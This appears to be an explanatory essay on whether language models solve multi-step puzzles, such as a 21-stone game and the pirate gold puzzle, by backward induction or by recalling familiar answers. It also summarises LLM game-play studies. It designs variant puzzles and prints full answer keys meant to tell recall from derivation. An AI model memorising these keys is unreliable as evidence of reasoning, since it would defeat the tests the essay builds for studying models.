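# Do language models solve multi-step logic puzzles by backward induction or by recalling familiar patterns?

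## Backward induction and three ways to reach a right answer

Backward induction is a method for solving a sequence of decisions by settling the last one first, then using each result to settle the one before it. Game theorists use it to analyze games in which players take turns, and it also solves well-known logic puzzles such as the pirate puzzle, in which a crew votes on how to divide its gold. Language models often answer these puzzles correctly. But the models were trained on textbooks and web pages that contain the puzzles and their solutions, so a correct answer may come from working backward or from recalling a solution from training.

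A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Later stages reward it for useful or correct output.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce long written reasoning, also called a chain of thought, before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "a sugar cube" and defended it line by line. A reasoning model tried a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before it settled on the coffee bean.

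Training of this kind does not have to assess the model's working. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) rewarded its R1-Zero model for correct final answers and for putting its working in the required place, but not for what the working contained. The model's accuracy on a set of American competition problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With this kind of reward, a correct answer earns the same score whether the model remembered a formula or worked out the solution from scratch. In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati cautions that nobody really understands how such models work internally, and that people have read too much thinking into their humanlike output.

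### Solving from the last decision

*Extensive Games with Perfect Information* (Osborne, 2004) introduces backward induction with an example of two firms. A challenger decides whether to enter a market that an incumbent holds. If the challenger stays out, it gets 1 and the incumbent gets 2. If it enters, the incumbent can either give way, in which case the challenger gets 2 and the incumbent gets 1, or fight, which leaves both with 0. Backward induction starts with the last decision, which is the incumbent's. The incumbent gives way because it gets 1 by doing so and 0 by fighting. The challenger can therefore expect 2 from entering and 1 from staying out, so it enters.

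A subgame is what remains of a game from a given decision onward. The incumbent's choice after entry is a subgame, and so is the whole game. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of plans in which no player gains by deviating in any subgame, including those never reached. Suppose the incumbent plans to fight and the challenger therefore stays out. Neither firm gains by changing its own plan alone, so the pair of plans is a Nash equilibrium, which is a weaker and more familiar standard. But if the challenger did enter, fighting would cost the incumbent 1, so the plan to fight is an empty threat. Subgame perfection rules it out because the incumbent's plan must also hold up in the subgame after entry, even though play never reaches it.

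For longer games, Osborne's procedure is to solve every subgame with one move left, take those results as given, solve the subgames with two moves left, and continue back to the start. It needs an end to start from, so games that can go on forever are a problem. Ties are also a problem. If fighting also gave the incumbent a payoff of 1, the challenger couldn't use the method to predict what would happen after entry. The lecture notes *Backward Induction and Subgame Perfection* point out that when no ties arise, every finite game in which players see all earlier moves has exactly one solution of this kind. The notes also give Zermelo's theorem: in such a game between two players, with only wins, losses and draws, either one player can force a win or both can force a draw.

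### Twenty-one stones

The example for the rest of this section comes from Ferguson, in *Game Theory*, a set of course notes. Two players take turns removing 1, 2 or 3 stones from a pile of 21, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The game has no draws, so every pile size is either won or lost for the player about to move, assuming that both play as well as possible. A pile of *n* stones is won exactly when some legal move leaves the opponent a lost pile:

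*n* is won if *n* − *s* is lost for at least one legal move *s*; otherwise *n* is lost.

Backward induction starts at the end of the game. Zero stones is lost for the player to move, because the opponent has just taken the last one. One, two and three are won, because the player can take everything. Four is lost, because every move leaves one, two or three, and the opponent wins from any of these. Five, six and seven are won, because the player can leave four. Eight is lost, because every move leaves five, six or seven.

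The pattern continues because whenever a player facing a multiple of four takes *s* stones, the opponent can take 4 − *s* and leave another multiple of four, until no stones remain. So 12, 16 and 20 are also lost for the player to move. From 21, the first player can win, but only by taking 1, which leaves 20. Taking 2 or 3 leaves 19 or 18, from which the opponent can win.

A model that answers "take 1" could have reached that answer in at least three ways. Answer recall means giving the known answer to a familiar puzzle without using the details of the one posed. This puzzle is familiar enough for that. For example, *Fun with Combinatorial Games* (Wagner, 2018) adapted it from Ferguson for a mathematics circle, with the same 21 and the same three moves. Rule recall means recognising the type of puzzle and applying a known formula or solution pattern to its numbers, here "leave a multiple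 of four". Derivation means computing each stage from the next, as in the labelling above, so that a change in a later stage carries through to the answer.

Changing the size of the pile is enough to expose answer recall. With 22 stones the right move is to take 2, so a model that recalls "take 1" gets it wrong. The formula still gives the right move, so distinguishing rule recall from derivation requires changing the rules.

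Now suppose the player who takes the last stone loses. A player who faces zero stones has won, because the opponent took the last one. A player who faces one stone must take it and loses. A player who faces two, three or four stones can leave one and win. A player who faces five loses, because every move leaves two, three or four. Continuing this way, the losing piles are 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21, so the first player loses when the game starts with 21 stones.

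Another variant keeps the original ending but lets players take 1, 3 or 4 stones. For the player to move, zero is lost and one is won. Two is lost because the only legal move leaves one. Three and four are won by taking every stone, and five and six are won by leaving two. Seven is lost because the possible moves leave six, four or three, which are all won for the opponent. Each label depends only on the four before it, and from here the pattern repeats every seven stones. Ferguson works through this version in full and finds that the lost piles are those that leave a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by seven. Twenty-one leaves a remainder of 0, so the first player loses again.

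| Puzzle posed | Correct answer, as derivation gives it | Answer recall | Rule recall with "leave a multiple of four" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 stones, take 1, 2 or 3, last stone wins | take 1 | take 1 | take 1 |
| 22 stones, otherwise the same | take 2 | take 1 | take 2 |
| 21 stones, last stone loses | first player loses | take 1 | take 1 |
| 21 stones, take 1, 3 or 4 | first player loses | take 1 | take 1 |
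| 21 stones, take 1, 3 or 4, last stone loses | take 4 | take 1 | take 1 |

The bottom row combines the two changes to guard against a solver that has merely learned to expect a catch. Such a solver could answer "the first player loses" to either change alone and be right both times. With both changes, the player to move loses if the pile has remainder 1 or 3 when divided by seven, so the first player wins by taking 4 and leaving 17.

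Derivation gives the right answer in every row, provided that the solver makes no slips. Answer recall fails after every change. Whether rule recall works depends on which rules the solver knows. Someone who knows the last-stone-loses version of the formula ("leave one more than a multiple of four") gets the third row right without labelling any positions. Even a broader rule can fail. "Leave a multiple of one more than the largest move" is correct whenever the legal moves run from 1 upward without a gap. For moves of 1, 3 and 4, it gives multiples of five, so the solver would again take 1 and leave 20. The rule fails here because a player would have to take 2 to restore a multiple of five after the opponent takes 3, and 2 is not a legal move.

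Ferguson sets the last-stone-loses game as an exercise and prints the complete solution for moves of 1, 3 and 4, so a model that learned that page well could answer the fourth row by recalling the rule. A model that knew enough rules could answer any single variant this way.

### Derivation as dependence

An answer comes from derivation, rather than one of the other routes, if changing a later stage of the game changes the answer in the way the recursion prescribes.

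Suppose we change the original game so that a player who faces exactly four stones may take all four. That pile is now won. Five becomes lost, because every move from it leaves a won pile, and the same reasoning makes 9, 13, 17 and 21 lost. A rule that applies only at four stones therefore makes the first player lose from 21. Now suppose the only change is that a player who faces exactly six stones may not take three. That player still wins by taking two, so no label changes and the answer is still to take 1. A solver that derives its answer should change it after the first edit and keep it after the second.

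*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the same logic to separate memory from reasoning on school mathematics problems. A model that has memorised an answer should repeat it after a small edit changes the question's meaning, and should struggle when the question is reworded but means the same thing. If the model is reasoning, its answer should change only when the meaning does. The paper considers only these two possibilities. Rule recall falls between them, since it responds to changed numbers but can ignore a changed condition.

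Defining a computation by its dependences is an established idea in philosophy. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) argue, roughly, that for a physical system to carry out an algorithm, there must be a mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's under which intervening on the system has the same effects as the corresponding intervention in the algorithm. Matching the algorithm's outputs in ordinary runs is not enough. For the stone game, meeting this standard would mean finding something inside the model that represents "four is lost", flipping it, and seeing the verdict on 21 flip.

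This is a stricter requirement than editing the puzzle and checking the new answer. Edits change only the input, so a solver that had memorized a separate rule for each edit tried would pass every test. Such a solver becomes less plausible as the edits become more numerous and unusual, so these tests are still worth running.

### What one correct answer leaves open

"Take 1" is weak evidence of how a model solved the puzzle. There are only three legal moves, so a random guess is right a third of the time. All three routes also give the same answer on the standard puzzle, so repeating it a hundred times would measure the model's reliability without showing which route it took. *A2RBench* (2026), a benchmark of abstract rule-finding, gives a small example of the same problem. A model that answers [10, 12] for the input [5, 6] may have found the intended rule, "double each element", or a needlessly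 specific one, or a complicated polynomial that happens to fit the examples.

Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue against judging reasoning by accuracy alone. They distinguish three ways to produce a correct answer. Memorization is near-exact reproduction and breaks under small changes of wording. Comprehension, as they use the term, relies on learned associations that survive paraphrase. Reasoning is a search in which both the next step and when to stop depend on intermediate results. They also argue that practice can change which of these a model uses for the same task. A model that has seen three problems of a type may have to reason about the fourth, while one that has seen ten thousand may complete the next almost automatically.

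On that scheme a well-drilled stone formula would probably count as comprehension, which seems too harsh. To apply "leave a multiple of four" properly, a solver has to infer that the last stone wins and that the moves run from 1 to 3 without a gap, then divide 21 by four and take away the remainder, and each of these steps can go wrong. The formula is also a theorem that someone found, or at least proved, by working backward, and using it is no more a cheat than using the quadratic formula. With 21 million stones it is clearly better than labelling, which takes one step for every stone, while division takes hardly more work than it does with 21. Ferguson labels only as far as eight before generalising to multiples of four.

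A student who has learned the formula and answers "take 1" has also reasoned, but an examiner who hears only the answer cannot tell whether the student could have found the formula unaided. Most people apparently could not do so at once. In *Epiphany in the Game of 21* (Butler, Dufwenberg and Sundaram, 2010), participants played a game simple enough to compute in full, and most of them failed at first. If a model is recalling a rule, we can predict that it will go wrong wherever a condition of the rule has subtly changed.

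Some older results are what we would expect if models recalled rules. *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (Oh, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on Nim, in which players remove objects from heaps and a known formula gives the winning moves from the heap sizes. GPT-4o chose the best move 95% of the time in Nim but only 33% of the time in Fibonacci Nim, in which a player may take at most twice what the opponent has just taken. The drop would make sense if GPT-4o recalled the formula for Nim but had none for Fibonacci Nim. But Fibonacci Nim may also be harder to work out, because the legal moves depend on the opponent's last move, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-4o relied on recall. The strongest of the newer models tested in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, 2026) played Nim optimally,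 but that result doesn't show how they found their moves.

With a puzzle this small, the main doubt about a current reasoning model is probably what it does when the puzzle looks familiar and a formula is available, rather than whether it can do the backward induction. The 22 labels, from zero to 21, fit easily into the working that such a model writes. For a given model and kind of puzzle, tests have to show whether the answer depends on the later stages of the game actually posed. If it does, the answer should change when the recursion gives a different result and otherwise stay the same, across more variations than remembered answers and rules could plausibly cover.

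## Writing the puzzle and computing its correct answers

Testing whether a model derives its answers requires many versions of a puzzle and the correct answer to each. These answers, computed from the stated rules, make up the answer key. The pirate puzzle suits this test because it is famous and small differences in its wording change the answer. Its best-known account is *A Puzzle for Pirates* (1999), a Scientific American column by the mathematician Ian Stewart, who notes that the puzzle had already been circulating for at least ten years.

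Ten pirates have 100 gold coins to divide. The fiercest proposes a division, and everybody votes on it, including the proposer. If at least half vote for the division, it takes effect. Otherwise, the others throw the proposer overboard and the next fiercest makes a proposal. The pirates enjoy throwing one another overboard but prefer gold, and they dislike going overboard themselves. They cannot split coins, and they don't trust each other enough to make side deals. All are rational and know that the others are too.

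Stewart numbers the pirates upward from the meekest, P1, so each pirate keeps his number as the crew shrinks. With five pirates, P5 makes the first proposal.

### Five pirates, stage by stage

Divisions below run from the fiercest pirate to the meekest. A pirate left alone keeps all 100 coins.

With two pirates left, P2 proposes 100, 0. The proposal passes because his own vote is half of the total, and half is enough under the puzzle's rules.

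With three pirates left, P3 needs one vote besides his own. P1 will get nothing if the proposal fails, so P3 can win his vote with one coin, and he proposes 99, 0, 1. If P3 offered him nothing, P1 would get no gold either way and would vote no, because he would rather see P3 go overboard. This step relies on an indifference rule, which states how a player chooses between two equally good outcomes. Strictly speaking, Stewart's pirates are never indifferent, because they enjoy throwing someone overboard and that breaks every tie in gold. The effect is the same as a rule that pirates vote against a proposal when they would get equal gold either way.

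With four left, P4 again needs one other vote. P2 would get nothing from P3, so one coin is enough to win his vote, while P1 would get one coin from P3 and so would need two. P4 therefore offers P2 one coin and proposes 99, 0, 1, 0.

With five pirates left, P5 needs two other votes. P3 and P1 would get nothing if P4 proposed, so P5 offers them one coin each and proposes 98, 0, 1, 0, 1, listed from P5 down to P1.

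The economist Steven Landsburg posed the ten-pirate version in *Are You Smarter Than Google?* (2015), a post on his blog The Big Questions, and several readers made the same mistake. They reasoned that a pirate needs one more coin at each stage to give up the pleasure of another drowning. With four pirates left, they had P4 pay two coins to P1, overlooking P2, who would have accepted one. This reasoning leaves the proposer 96 coins with five pirates, and 80 instead of the correct 96 with ten. It therefore helps if the key records the division at every stage. A solver who answers 96 to the five-pirate puzzle has probably tried to work backward and made a mistake at the four-pirate stage, which is a different failure from giving the familiar 98 to a puzzle whose answer has changed.

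### Changing the rules

A one-rule variant keeps the original story but changes one condition so that the correct answer changes. Suppose a proposal now needs more than half of the votes. If only P2 and P1 remain, P2 needs P1's vote and won't get it, because P1 gets all 100 coins once P2 is gone. To survive, P2 will therefore vote for whatever P3 proposes, so P3 keeps all 100. P4 needs two other votes. He buys P2's and P1's for one coin each, since both would get nothing from P3, and keeps 98. P5 also needs two other votes. P3's vote costs one coin, because P4 would give him nothing, while P2's and P1's cost two each, because P4 would give them one. P5 buys P3's vote and one of the other two, and keeps 97.

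This variant is useful because P5's proposal needs three of the five votes whether the rule is "at least half" or "more than half". The change affects him only through the stages with two and four pirates, so a solver who looks only at the first vote will see no reason to change the answer from 98.

The next variant restores the original threshold and has indifferent pirates vote in favour. P1 will vote for P3's proposal even if it gives him no coins, because he would also get none from P2, so P3 keeps all 100. By the same reasoning, P4 would keep all 100, and so does P5. This variant also has to omit the sentence about the pleasure of throwing people overboard. That sentence would give a pirate who gets the same gold either way a reason to vote against, which contradicts the rule that indifferent pirates vote in favour.

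With one coin and the original rules, P2 keeps the coin when two pirates are left. P3 has to give it to P1. P4 gives it to P3 or P2, who would both get nothing under P3's proposal. P5 needs two other votes but can pay for only one. Everyone else survives if he fails, so nobody votes for him without payment, and he goes overboard whatever he offers.

Raising the threshold to more than half saves P5, so someone who assumes that a stricter vote must be worse for the proposer will get this puzzle wrong. With two pirates left, P2 is again doomed, so he votes for P3, who keeps the coin. P4 needs two other votes, each of which costs a coin, and he has only one. He is therefore doomed too and will vote for anything P5 proposes. P5 gives the coin to P1 or P2 and survives with nothing.

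| Version | Two left | Three left | Four left | Five left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules, 100 coins | 100, 0 | 99, 0, 1 | 99, 0, 1, 0 | 98, 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| More than half needed | P2 dies | 100, 0, 0 | 98, 0, 1, 1 | P5 keeps 97; 1 to P3; 2 to P2 or P1 |
| Indifferent pirates vote in favour | 100, 0 | 100, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| One coin | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 | P4 keeps 0; 1 to P3 or P2 | P5 dies |
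| One coin, more than half needed | P2 dies | 1, 0, 0 | P4 dies | P5 keeps 0; 1 to P2 or P1 |
| A pirate left alone loses the coins | 100, 0 | 99, 0, 1 | 99, 0, 1, 0 | 98, 0, 1, 0, 1 |

The last row is a control, like the ban on taking three from six stones in the earlier game. If the coins sink with the last proposer, a pirate left alone gets nothing, but P2 can still pass his own proposal, so the outcomes for larger groups don't change.

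### Checking the key with a program

Landsburg's derivation on The Big Questions calculates how many coins it takes to buy each pirate's vote, and is easy to turn into a short program. The program takes the number of pirates, the number of coins, the voting threshold and the indifference rule. It starts with one pirate who keeps all the coins, then adds pirates one at a time and stores how many coins each would get at that stage and whether he would survive.

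For each new proposer, the program calculates the price of every other pirate's vote. The vote of a pirate who would go overboard if the proposal failed costs nothing. Any other vote costs what that pirate would get if the proposal failed, plus one coin if indifferent pirates vote against. The program then buys the cheapest votes until the proposer has enough to pass the proposal. If he can afford them, he survives and keeps the rest of the coins. If he can't, he dies and everyone else gets what the previous stage gives them. These steps reproduce every row of the table, provided the program starts the control row with a lone pirate who has no coins.

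When two votes cost the same and the proposer needs only one of them, the program has to follow both choices. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) points out that because the choice at such a tie is arbitrary, there can be several backward-induction solutions. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) proves that all possible runs of backward induction, taken together, give exactly the subgame-perfect equilibria. A program that follows only one branch can therefore mark a correct answer wrong. On The Big Questions, one of Landsburg's readers posted a few lines of code that print the standard divisions for 1 to 16 pirates. The code takes the first acceptable division it finds, and the reader noted that he had assumed, without proving it, that each stage had only one best division. That assumption holds for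 the standard puzzle with so few pirates, but with five pirates and a threshold of more than half, the same approach would find only one of the two correct divisions.

The price method also assumes that a proposer does best by buying the cheapest votes. For small crews, a second program can check this by trying every possible division. There are about 4.6 million ways to divide 100 coins among five pirates. The program counts the votes for each one and keeps the divisions that pass and leave the proposer with the most coins. If the two programs disagree, at least one has a mistake.

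### Five hundred pirates

Stephen Omohundro sent Stewart a version with 500 pirates and the same 100 coins. The familiar pattern, in which the proposer gives one coin to every second pirate below him, still holds at P200. He needs 100 votes, including his own, so he pays one coin each to the 99 even-numbered pirates from P2 to P198 and keeps one.

P201 needs 101 votes. He gets exactly that many by adding his own vote to those of the 100 odd-numbered pirates from P1 to P199, who would get nothing from P200 and to whom he gives one coin each. P202 also needs 101 votes and gives away all 100 coins, but he can choose his 100 recipients from the 101 pirates who would get nothing from P201, so the solution is not unique from P202 on.

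P203 needs 102 votes. His own vote and 100 bought ones make 101, so he dies whatever he proposes. P203 will therefore vote for whatever P204 proposes, because he dies if P204 does. P204 needs 102 votes and gets them from himself, P203 and 100 bribed pirates. P205 can't count on any unbribed pirate's vote except his own, because P203 and P204 are both safe once he is gone. He dies, and so do P206 and P207. P208 needs 104 votes, and he gets them from himself, 100 bribed pirates, and P205, P206 and P207, who would all die if he did.

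The powers of two come from counting votes. Suppose P(200 + *k*) is a survivor, and consider the pirate *j* places above him, with everyone in between doomed. This pirate has his own vote, *j* − 1 free votes from the doomed pirates and 100 bought votes, for a total of 100 + *j*. He needs half of 200 + *k* + *j*, which is 100 + (*k* + *j*)/2. He has enough when *j* is at least *k*, so the next survivor is P(200 + 2*k*). Starting from P201, the survivors' distance above 200 doubles each time: 201, 202, 204, 208, 216, 232, 264, 328, 456, 712. With 500 pirates, the 44 pirates from P500 down to P457 go overboard, and P456 then makes a proposal that passes.

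Extending the familiar pattern to P500 would require him to pay 249 coins when he has only 100. A solver who notices that this is impossible may conclude that everyone above P200 dies. A reader of The Big Questions suggested this as one possible answer, with 300 deaths. Another reader corrected him from memory, giving 456 as 200 plus 256. A model tested on this version may also remember the answer, which has been in print since 1999.

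As in the stone game, changing the numbers can show that a model is recalling an answer, but not that it is recalling a rule. With 60 coins and 300 pirates, the only proposers above P120 who survive are those numbered 120 plus a power of two, so 52 pirates die and P248 survives. If the voting threshold changes too, the rule "twice the coins plus a power of two" gives the wrong answer. With 20 pirates and one coin, P18 is the first proposer to survive under the original threshold, so two pirates die. If a proposal needs more than half the votes, the highest-numbered proposers who survive are P5, P9 and P17, so three die.

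The variant with five pirates and one coin contains the same trap. P5 with one coin is in the same position as P203 with 100 coins, because each pirate's number is three more than twice the number of coins.

### Landsburg's objection

Landsburg set the ten-pirate puzzle in his classes for years and expected the standard answer, until a student, Matt Wampler-Doty, persuaded him that it was not the only one. In the third part of his series on The Big Questions, Landsburg describes an alternative that a reader had found. The fiercest pirate proposes to keep all 100 coins, and the other nine vote in favour even though they all want the proposal to fail. This is a Nash equilibrium because the proposal would still pass if any one pirate switched his vote, so none of them gains by switching. According to Landsburg, the standard argument relies on a hidden assumption that people always vote for the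 outcome they prefer.

Subgame perfection may not rule out these votes. The economist Nick Rowe raised the natural objection, that the votes are silly and subgame perfection should exclude them, in a discussion on another blog, Consulting by RPM's *Google and Game Theory* (2015). Another commenter, Keshav Srinivasan, answered that the pirates can keep voting in this odd way at later stages, almost to the end, so the strange equilibria are subgame perfect too. Rowe accepted that Srinivasan might well be right.

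In fact, every division of the coins in the five-pirate game is the outcome of some subgame-perfect equilibrium, so no answer from 0 to 100 would be wrong. For any division, even one that gives P5 nothing, suppose that all five pirates would vote for it and against every other division P5 could propose. P5 then has to propose it to survive. No pirate can change the result by switching their own vote, because a proposal needs three votes and the switch only turns five votes in favour into four, or none into one. If P5 does go overboard, the other four can play the standard solution.

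Landsburg's readers proposed several repairs, including having the pirates vote in turn and in public. Hummel, in *Binary Voting Agendas with Sequential Voting*, notes that sequential voting is a game of perfect information, in which every player sees all earlier moves, and that simultaneous voting is not. Backward induction then applies to the individual votes. Suppose P3 proposes 100, 0, 0 with three pirates left and votes for it. P2 votes against, because he gets everything if the proposal fails. P1 now has the deciding vote. He gets no gold either way and votes against, so P3 has to offer P1 a coin. The same argument works for larger crews. When every voter strictly prefers one result, the proposal passes exactly when enough pirates want it to. Bolle (2017), in *Simultaneous and Sequential Voting under General Decision Rules*, likewise finds a unique subgame-perfect equilibrium for roll-call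 votes, in a more general model where voting in favour can itself make a voter better or worse off.

Another fix is to assume that each pirate has a tiny chance of casting the wrong vote by accident. Any vote might then be decisive, so each pirate does better to vote for the outcome he wants. Game theorists call an equilibrium that survives such accidents trembling-hand perfect, and two of the commenters argued that only the standard solution qualifies. However, the accidents have to be vanishingly rare. If they are more likely than that, a proposer who fears death more than any loss of gold should buy more votes than he needs to pass his proposal.

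A simpler reply is to rule out weakly dominated votes, which never do better than the alternative and sometimes do worse, such as a vote for a proposal you want to fail. A commenter on The Big Questions pointed out that much of the research on voting games excludes such votes for this reason. Landsburg was not persuaded that rationality requires excluding them. In his puzzle each pirate takes the others' strategies as given, and if you know that nine others will vote in favour, you lose nothing by doing the same.

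I think Landsburg is right about the logic. A test writer can close the gap by stating in one sentence that each pirate votes for a proposal exactly when he prefers the outcome if it passes to the outcome if it fails. *The Perfectly Logical Pirates* (2026), a solution written by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro for 100 pirates and 10,000 coins, includes a rule of this kind. It also has indifferent pirates vote against, and its answer, that the first pirate keeps 9,951 coins, is correct.

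### Rules to state before marking an answer wrong

The following wording is enough for the five-pirate puzzle:

> Five pirates, P1 to P5, must divide 100 indivisible coins. The highest-numbered pirate aboard proposes a division, and everyone aboard votes on it, including the proposer. If at least half vote in favour, the division takes effect and the game ends. Otherwise the proposer goes overboard with nothing and the next pirate proposes. Each pirate cares first about staying aboard and then about getting as many coins as he can, and about nothing else. He votes in favour exactly when he prefers the outcome if the proposal passes to the outcome if it fails. The pirates cannot make deals. All of them know these rules and expect everyone to follow them at every stage, whatever has happened before. What does P5 propose, and does he survive?

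The sentence about voting addresses Landsburg's objection and also sets the indifference rule, since a pirate who prefers neither outcome votes against. For the variant where indifferent pirates vote in favour, the sentence should read that a pirate votes against exactly when he prefers the outcome if the proposal fails.

The wording doesn't say that pirates enjoy throwing each other overboard. That preference is no longer needed, and it causes trouble in large crews. If P456's proposal failed, 128 pirates would go overboard before another proposal passed, so a pirate bribed by P456 would have to prefer one coin to all of those drownings. Landsburg's readers argued over whether two drownings might be worth a coin under his wording. *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which uses the game in a benchmark for models, avoids most of this trouble by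 ranking survival first, gold second and the chance to eliminate others third.

The sentence about what the pirates expect addresses another complaint from Landsburg's readers. Some argued that if the others had just thrown a pirate overboard for making the standard proposal, the next one would be frightened and offer more. A solver who gives this answer may well be right about real people, but the test should make clear that the question is about players who follow the rules.

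Retellings often omit one of these rules. The historical note to *The Perfectly Logical Pirates* lists details that vary between versions and change the calculation, including the voting threshold, how an indifferent pirate votes, and the numbers of pirates and coins. Suppose a version with five pirates and 100 coins leaves out how indifferent pirates vote and whether pirates enjoy drownings. Then P5 can keep 98, 99 or 100 coins, depending on which pirates vote in favour when they would get the same either way. A model that answers 100 and explains that indifferent pirates accept has solved the puzzle as posed, while a model that answers 98 may have assumed the usual rule or remembered the usual answer.

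Even when the puzzle states every rule, some variants have more than one correct division, as when P5 can give two coins to either P2 or P1. It is better to ask for the full division and accept every one that the program finds. Asking only how many coins the proposer keeps would avoid the ambiguity, but a full division is harder to guess and shows more about where a wrong answer came from.

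## Asking for the solution or letting the model play

The question in the five-pirate puzzle is what P5 proposes when every player follows the stated rules, so the correct answer is the solution of the game. A tester could instead tell a model that it is P5, have other models or simple programs cast the votes, and record the division it offers. In much of the research on language models and game theory, the models play in this way.

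A player can solve a game and still choose a different move. P5 may know that he can keep 98 coins and offer an equal split anyway, because it seems fairer or because he doubts that the other pirates have worked out what they would get later. A player can also make the equilibrium move out of habit or by luck. Moves therefore measure backward induction only indirectly, since they also depend on the player's goals and its expectations of the others. A question about perfectly rational players measures it directly because it fixes those goals and expectations in advance.

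### Ten announced rounds

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games. Several were versions of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the standard version, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player more points whatever the other does. The prompts included the number of rounds (ten) and all earlier moves, and labeled the options with neutral letters such as J and F.

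Backward induction works here even though the players move at the same time, because each round has only one equilibrium once the later rounds are settled. Nothing follows round 10, so both players defect in it. In round 9 they know that both will defect in round 10 whatever they do now, so cooperating can't earn a later reward, and they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they defect from round 1 onward.

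The models behaved very differently. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each model cooperated, and how often it cooperated just after its opponent cooperated or defected.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 55.6 | 56.9 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 60.9 | 32.2 | 88.7 | 8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 54.1 | 0.0 | 77.5 | 2.8 |
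| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 47.1 | 1.5 | 72.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in about 57% of final rounds. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54% through round 9, then fell to zero in round 10. GPT-5 Nano hardly ever cooperated. Affonso cites research in which people cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

These rates pool ten cooperation games, only four of which are prisoner's dilemmas. Backward induction doesn't predict zero cooperation in all of them. In the commons dilemma, for example, two players harvest a shared resource that collapses if they take more than 70 units in total, and taking 35 each is an equilibrium. Gemini 3 Pro's pooled rate of zero means its rate was zero in every game, but Opus 4.6's rate in the prisoner's dilemmas could differ from its pooled 57%.

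The opponents matter too. Affonso's nine frontier models, which include all those in the table except GPT-5 Nano, played only against fixed programs. One was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in round 1 and then copies the other player's last move, and others always defected or chose at random. Opus 4.6 nearly always cooperated after its opponent cooperated and rarely did after a defection, so its 57% cooperation rate in round 10 probably reflects how many of the programs had cooperated in round 9. Its rate barely changed from round 9 to round 10, so the approaching end of the game seems to have had little effect on how it played.

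### What defecting in round 10 shows

Gemini 3 Pro's moves do depend on the end of the game. But working out what to do in round 10 is only the first step of backward induction, and a player can take it just by noticing that nobody can retaliate afterwards. The next step is to use that result to work out round 9. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated exactly as often in round 9 as in round 8, so its moves are no evidence that it took this step or any of the eight that lead from there to round 1. Affonso concludes that the model has absorbed the logic of finite repetition more completely than its overall cooperation rate suggests, but the moves support that conclusion only for the last round.

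A player who had followed the argument back to round 1 could have made the same moves. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, 1982) showed that a small doubt about the opponent can make it rational to cooperate for most of the game. Suppose, to simplify their model, that the opponent either plays tit-for-tat or always defects. A player could cooperate until the opponent defects or round 10 arrives, and defect from then on. Against tit-for-tat, this plan earns nine times 3 plus 5, or 32 points, while defecting throughout earns 5 plus nine times 1, or 14. Against an opponent who always defects, the plan earns 9 points instead of 10. The plan therefore earns more on average than constant defection if the chance of facing tit-for-tat is more than one in 19.

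Affonso favours this reputation-building account of the Gemini models and adds that their written reasoning contains words about trust and reputation through round 9, then switches to words such as "defect". That is consistent with the account, but also with a model having learned the common advice to cooperate until the last round. Cooperating for nine rounds and then defecting is also the best play against tit-for-tat.

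Affonso suggests that training has led Claude Opus 4.6 to pursue cooperation for its own sake. As evidence, Affonso reports that a model's cooperation can be predicted better from its developer than from its size or reasoning ability, and that the Anthropic models mention fairness in their reasoning even in the final round. But cooperation by Claude Sonnet 4.5, also from Anthropic, fell by almost half in round 10. Affonso also acknowledges that the design can't rule out the simpler possibility that these models don't apply backward induction to decisions about cooperation.

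GPT-5 Nano came closest to the equilibrium, but its moves are no better evidence of backward induction. A player can defect in all ten rounds without working backward, by treating each round as the only one and seeing that defecting gives a higher payoff in a single round.

### The centipede game

The centipede game looks like a better test because the players move in turn and each decision is simple. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) defines it as a game in which two players alternately choose to take or pass. Taking ends the game and gives the taker the larger of two payoffs. Passing increases the larger payoff and gives the other player the choice, but if that player then takes, the one who passed gets less than they would have by taking first.

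Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, used a version with six decisions. Player A makes the odd-numbered ones and player B the even-numbered ones. Payoffs go to A first and then to B:

| Decision | Player to move | Payoffs if that player takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30, 10 |
| 2 | B | 20, 60 |
| 3 | A | 90, 30 |
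| 4 | B | 40, 120 |
| 5 | A | 150, 50 |
| 6 | B | 60, 180 |

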